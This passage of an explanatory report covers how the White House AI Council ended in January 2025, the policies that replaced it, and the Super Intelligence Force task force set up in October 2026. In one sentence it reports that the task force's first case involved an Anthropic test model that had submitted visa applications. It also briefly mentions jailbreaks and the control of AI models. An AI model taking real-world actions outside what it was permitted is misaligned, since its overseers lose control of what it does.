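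Officials in the Executive Office of the President told GAO's auditors that the Council had met "approximately every 4 to 6 weeks" since October 2023. At that rate it would have met about six to eight times by June 2024, but only two meetings have known dates. The officials were describing their own work, and GAO gave no dates, agendas or attendance. Still, people are usually more careful with auditors than with reporters, and the Council probably did meet more often than the public record shows. At the reported rate, three or four meetings should have taken place during the period covered by Su's calendars, April to July 2024. The calendars name none, though they have gaps in which those meetings could have occurred.

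GAO returned to the subject a year later in *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025). Officials at OMB and OSTP declined to meet the auditors, though OSTP sent written comments. The review described the rules in force in July 2025 but did not check whether agencies had followed them. It did, however, show slow progress on earlier recommendations. In December 2023 GAO had made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, many of which kept incomplete or inaccurate lists of their AI systems. By July 2025 three agencies had carried out four of the recommendations, the same number as a year earlier.

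The 2025 review counted 94 government-wide requirements on AI and ten groups that oversaw or advised on federal AI work. Trump had revoked the order by then, and the White House AI Council was not among the ten.

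## How the Council ended and what replaced it

President Trump ended the Council on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, by revoking the order that created it. He did not mention the Council, and none of the reasons he gave that day concerned AI. Much of the agencies' work under the order continued after the revocation, either because it had another legal basis or because Trump's officials chose to keep it in a changed form. The Council had no direct successor for more than twenty months, during which a few White House aides led federal AI policy. Then, in October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force.

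### Two orders in four days

Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). It canceled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, by Trump's count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The AI order is the 59th item, listed only by number, date and title. In the opening section of Executive Order 14148, Trump attacked diversity programs, border policy and climate regulation. The AI order's section on equity and civil rights may explain why it was on the list, but Trump did not say so.

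The list also included the order behind the Gender Policy Council, whose director had a seat on the AI Council. It did not include Biden's competition order, so the Competition Council survived until Trump revoked that order separately. Trump also left in place on his first day an order on AI infrastructure that Biden had signed six days earlier. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, a copy of the federal code with its notes, dates that order's revocation to July 23, 2025.

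Trump gave his reasons on January 23 in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that the country must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and that some existing policies were barriers to innovation. The new policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

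Executive Order 14148 ended the Council, not this second order, issued on January 23. The note in the federal code lists Executive Order 14148 as the one that revoked Executive Order 14110, and the text of both orders supports this. In the first section of the January 23 order, Trump wrote that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but the sections that follow only start reviews, and they refer to Executive Order 14110 as already revoked. That December, in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump nonetheless credited the January 23 order with the revocation.

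### Why the Council ended at once

Section 12 of the order was the Council's only legal basis, since Congress had not passed a law establishing it. Once Trump revoked the order, no one had authority to convene the Council or sit on it. He did not need to arrange a closure, because Section 12 had given the Council no staff or budget of its own.

Congress had required some other AI bodies by statute, which a president cannot repeal by executive order. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, for example, required the government to have an office coordinating AI research.

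Even without the revocation, the Council would have lost almost all its members that day, including Reed, because they were leaving with Biden. Stephen Miller, the new deputy chief of staff for policy, who was best known for his work on immigration, would have automatically become chair under Section 12.

### The argument over revocation

Trump had promised during the campaign to repeal the order. In its 2024 platform, the Republican Party called the order dangerous and said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. In December 2025 Trump described it as "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry".

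That description is hard to reconcile with an order that mostly assigned tasks to federal agencies and required AI companies to file reports, not seek permission. Trump identified no barriers in the January 23 order and told officials to look for them.

A better argument for revocation concerns where the order was heading. The White House made it in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, which described the order as foreshadowing an onerous regulatory regime. Commerce had already proposed rules for developers and cloud companies, and growing computing power would have brought more models over a fixed reporting threshold. Someone who expected reporting requirements to become licensing requirements had a reason to revoke the order early, although Biden had not proposed licenses in it.

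The complaint about ideology mixed two meanings of bias. Biden had mostly used the word for discrimination, such as software that screens out tenants or patients because of their race. Trump was concerned about AI systems with a political slant. An administration could have dropped the policy on discrimination and adopted one on political slant without changing the order's provisions on biological weapons or hacking.

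The most serious objection to the revocation is that it ended the requirement for developers to give the government safety test results for their most powerful models. Trump revoked the whole order before reviewing its parts, and nothing in the January 23 order replaced this requirement.

### What survived the order

Revoking an executive order does not automatically cancel what agencies have done under it, such as publishing guidelines, signing contracts or hiring staff. Trump therefore ordered two overlapping reviews. In Executive Order 14148 he told his domestic and economic policy directors to review everything done under all the revoked orders. In Executive Order 14179 he told three other officials to review the AI actions: the science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted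 with the new policy, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law".

The presidential instruction behind the safety-test reports ended with the order, and the Commerce Department had not finalized its proposed rule on quarterly reports when Biden left office. But the Defense Production Act is a statute, so Trump and later presidents kept the power to demand information under it.

Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 and its companion memorandum on buying AI, M-24-18. OMB replaced them with M-25-21 and M-25-22 on April 3, 2025, about ten days late. The new guidance emphasized adopting AI quickly more than the old guidance had, but kept much of its structure. Agencies still had to test risky systems before use, assess their impact, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. OMB merged "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one "high-impact" category and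 dropped the separate duty to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination.

OMB memorandum M-25-21 kept the agencies' chief AI officers and their own council. Congress had already told OMB, in the AI in Government Act of 2020, to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, so OMB had a reason to keep both under any president. The White House AI Council had no such statute and no permanent office responsible for it.

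**The AI Safety Institute.** The revocation did not directly affect the institute, because the order had not created it. In June 2025 Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it kept a good part of its testing work. He made it the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also had to evaluate foreign AI systems and resist foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome to American companies.

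In a May 2025 executive order meant to make biological research safer, Trump told OSTP to revise or replace the framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA. Given that aim, he was revising Biden's policy more than rejecting it.

Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI was separate from the order that had called for it and outlasted that order by about 17 months. Trump rescinded it in a new memorandum signed in June 2026, according to Particle.news' *Trump Orders Rapid AI Integration Across U.S. Military and Intelligence*. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the replacement aimed to speed up adoption while keeping systems "robust, steerable, controllable". The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reported that it gave agencies 120 days to update their purchasing procedures so that they could quickly bring in models from several vendors,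 and gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons.

### A smaller circle of coordinators

In Executive Order 14179, Trump told the same three officials who were reviewing Biden's work to write an AI action plan within 180 days, in coordination with OMB and the economic and domestic policy advisers. Department heads took part only if the science adviser or the national security adviser considered them relevant, whereas Biden's order had automatically given 14 of them seats on the Council.

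David Sacks, a technology investor, became the special adviser for AI and crypto. Michael Kratsios was the science adviser, and the Senate confirmed him as director of OSTP on March 25, 2025, according to the House Science Committee's briefing for a hearing on the plan (2026). By then, the White House had asked the public for ideas and received more than 10,000 comments.

Their positions also made Sacks and Kratsios co-chairs of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of outside experts. Trump had revoked Biden's order on PCAST on his first day and relaunched it that week with up to 24 members, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). PCAST advises the president, so it could not take over the Council's job of coordinating agencies.

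OSTP led the work on *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on July 23, 2025. The plan recommended more than 90 federal actions on innovation, infrastructure and international policy. It usually named the agencies that should act but, unlike Biden's order, generally set no deadlines.

The plan did not revive the White House AI Council, which was supposed to cover AI policy as a whole. It made the Chief AI Officers Council, which OMB had convened, the primary venue for coordinating agencies' own adoption of AI. This left wider questions, such as export policy and the risks of new models, to Trump's advisers and individual departments.

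Three officials can agree on a text faster than 29, and they produced the plan roughly on time. But a department that had not helped write the plan and had no deadline in it could easily put off its tasks.

In June 2026, the same month as the national security memorandum, Trump signed an order on voluntary government reviews of advanced models. The government was again asking developers for information about their models, this time without requiring it.

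### The Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order directing the executive branch to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to the Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump Announces Creation of ‘Super Intelligence Task Force’*. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* noted that the order kept the existing statutory definition of AI for the time being and gave the science adviser 60 days to propose a new one to Congress. Despite its name, the new task force therefore dealt with much the same technology as the Council.

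Trump announced the task force on social media on October 4, days after hosting AI executives at the White House. He said they had signed a voluntary accord, under which the companies would in effect police themselves. The task force would coordinate the federal effort to keep the country ahead and protect Americans' interests, and would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and companies. It would report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

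Clayton, the chair, had become director of national intelligence only that summer and previously run the Securities and Exchange Commission. The other three leaders were Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

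The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter. This started a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The members agreed to commission a report on risk from PCAST, covering:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses
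- the control of AI models and accountability for them

PCAST is a slightly awkward choice for that last subject. When the American Institute of Physics reviewed PCAST's membership, the only university scientist was the physicist John Martinis. Other members included Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who know the technology well but have large financial interests in companies whose models the report would cover. The White House had said it would appoint more members, which could change the balance.

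Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of a working group on the accord. Michael's job was to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated.

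It is unclear what they could do to a company that ignored them. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Stan, and Trump has called the accord "morally binding". Biden's reporting requirement also covered planned training and test results, and it was backed by a statute. Still, Ferguson runs an agency that can investigate companies on its own authority, so companies may take the warning more seriously than the accord.

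Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, was fairly supportive in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. He thought industry could regulate itself effectively, but that safety and public trust would also require government and other groups to take part.

| | White House AI Council | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|
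| Basis | Section 12 of Executive Order 14110 | Trump's announcement of October 4, 2026; charter adopted October 15 |
| Chair | Deputy chief of staff for policy | Director of national intelligence |
| Members | Chair and 28 other listed officials, or their designees | Four leaders, including the chair; Vance and Bessent also belong |
| Task | Coordinate agencies' work on AI policy | Coordinate the federal effort on AI and consult companies and the public |
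| Reports to | Not specified in Section 12 | The president and his chief of staff |
| Time limit | None | 120 days to settle its approach |

Two of the four leaders, Kupor and Ferguson, come from agencies that had no named seat on the Council. Reed, who chaired the Council, worked inside the White House and had few departmental interests to defend. The new chair, Clayton, leads the intelligence agencies and may see AI more as a security problem. But Clayton's three colleagues have assigned jobs, which Section 12 did not give to anyone on the Council.

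The 120 days, counted from the first meeting, end on February 12, 2027. Answers are due by then, but the task force will not necessarily end on that date, and Trump could extend or close it as he likes.
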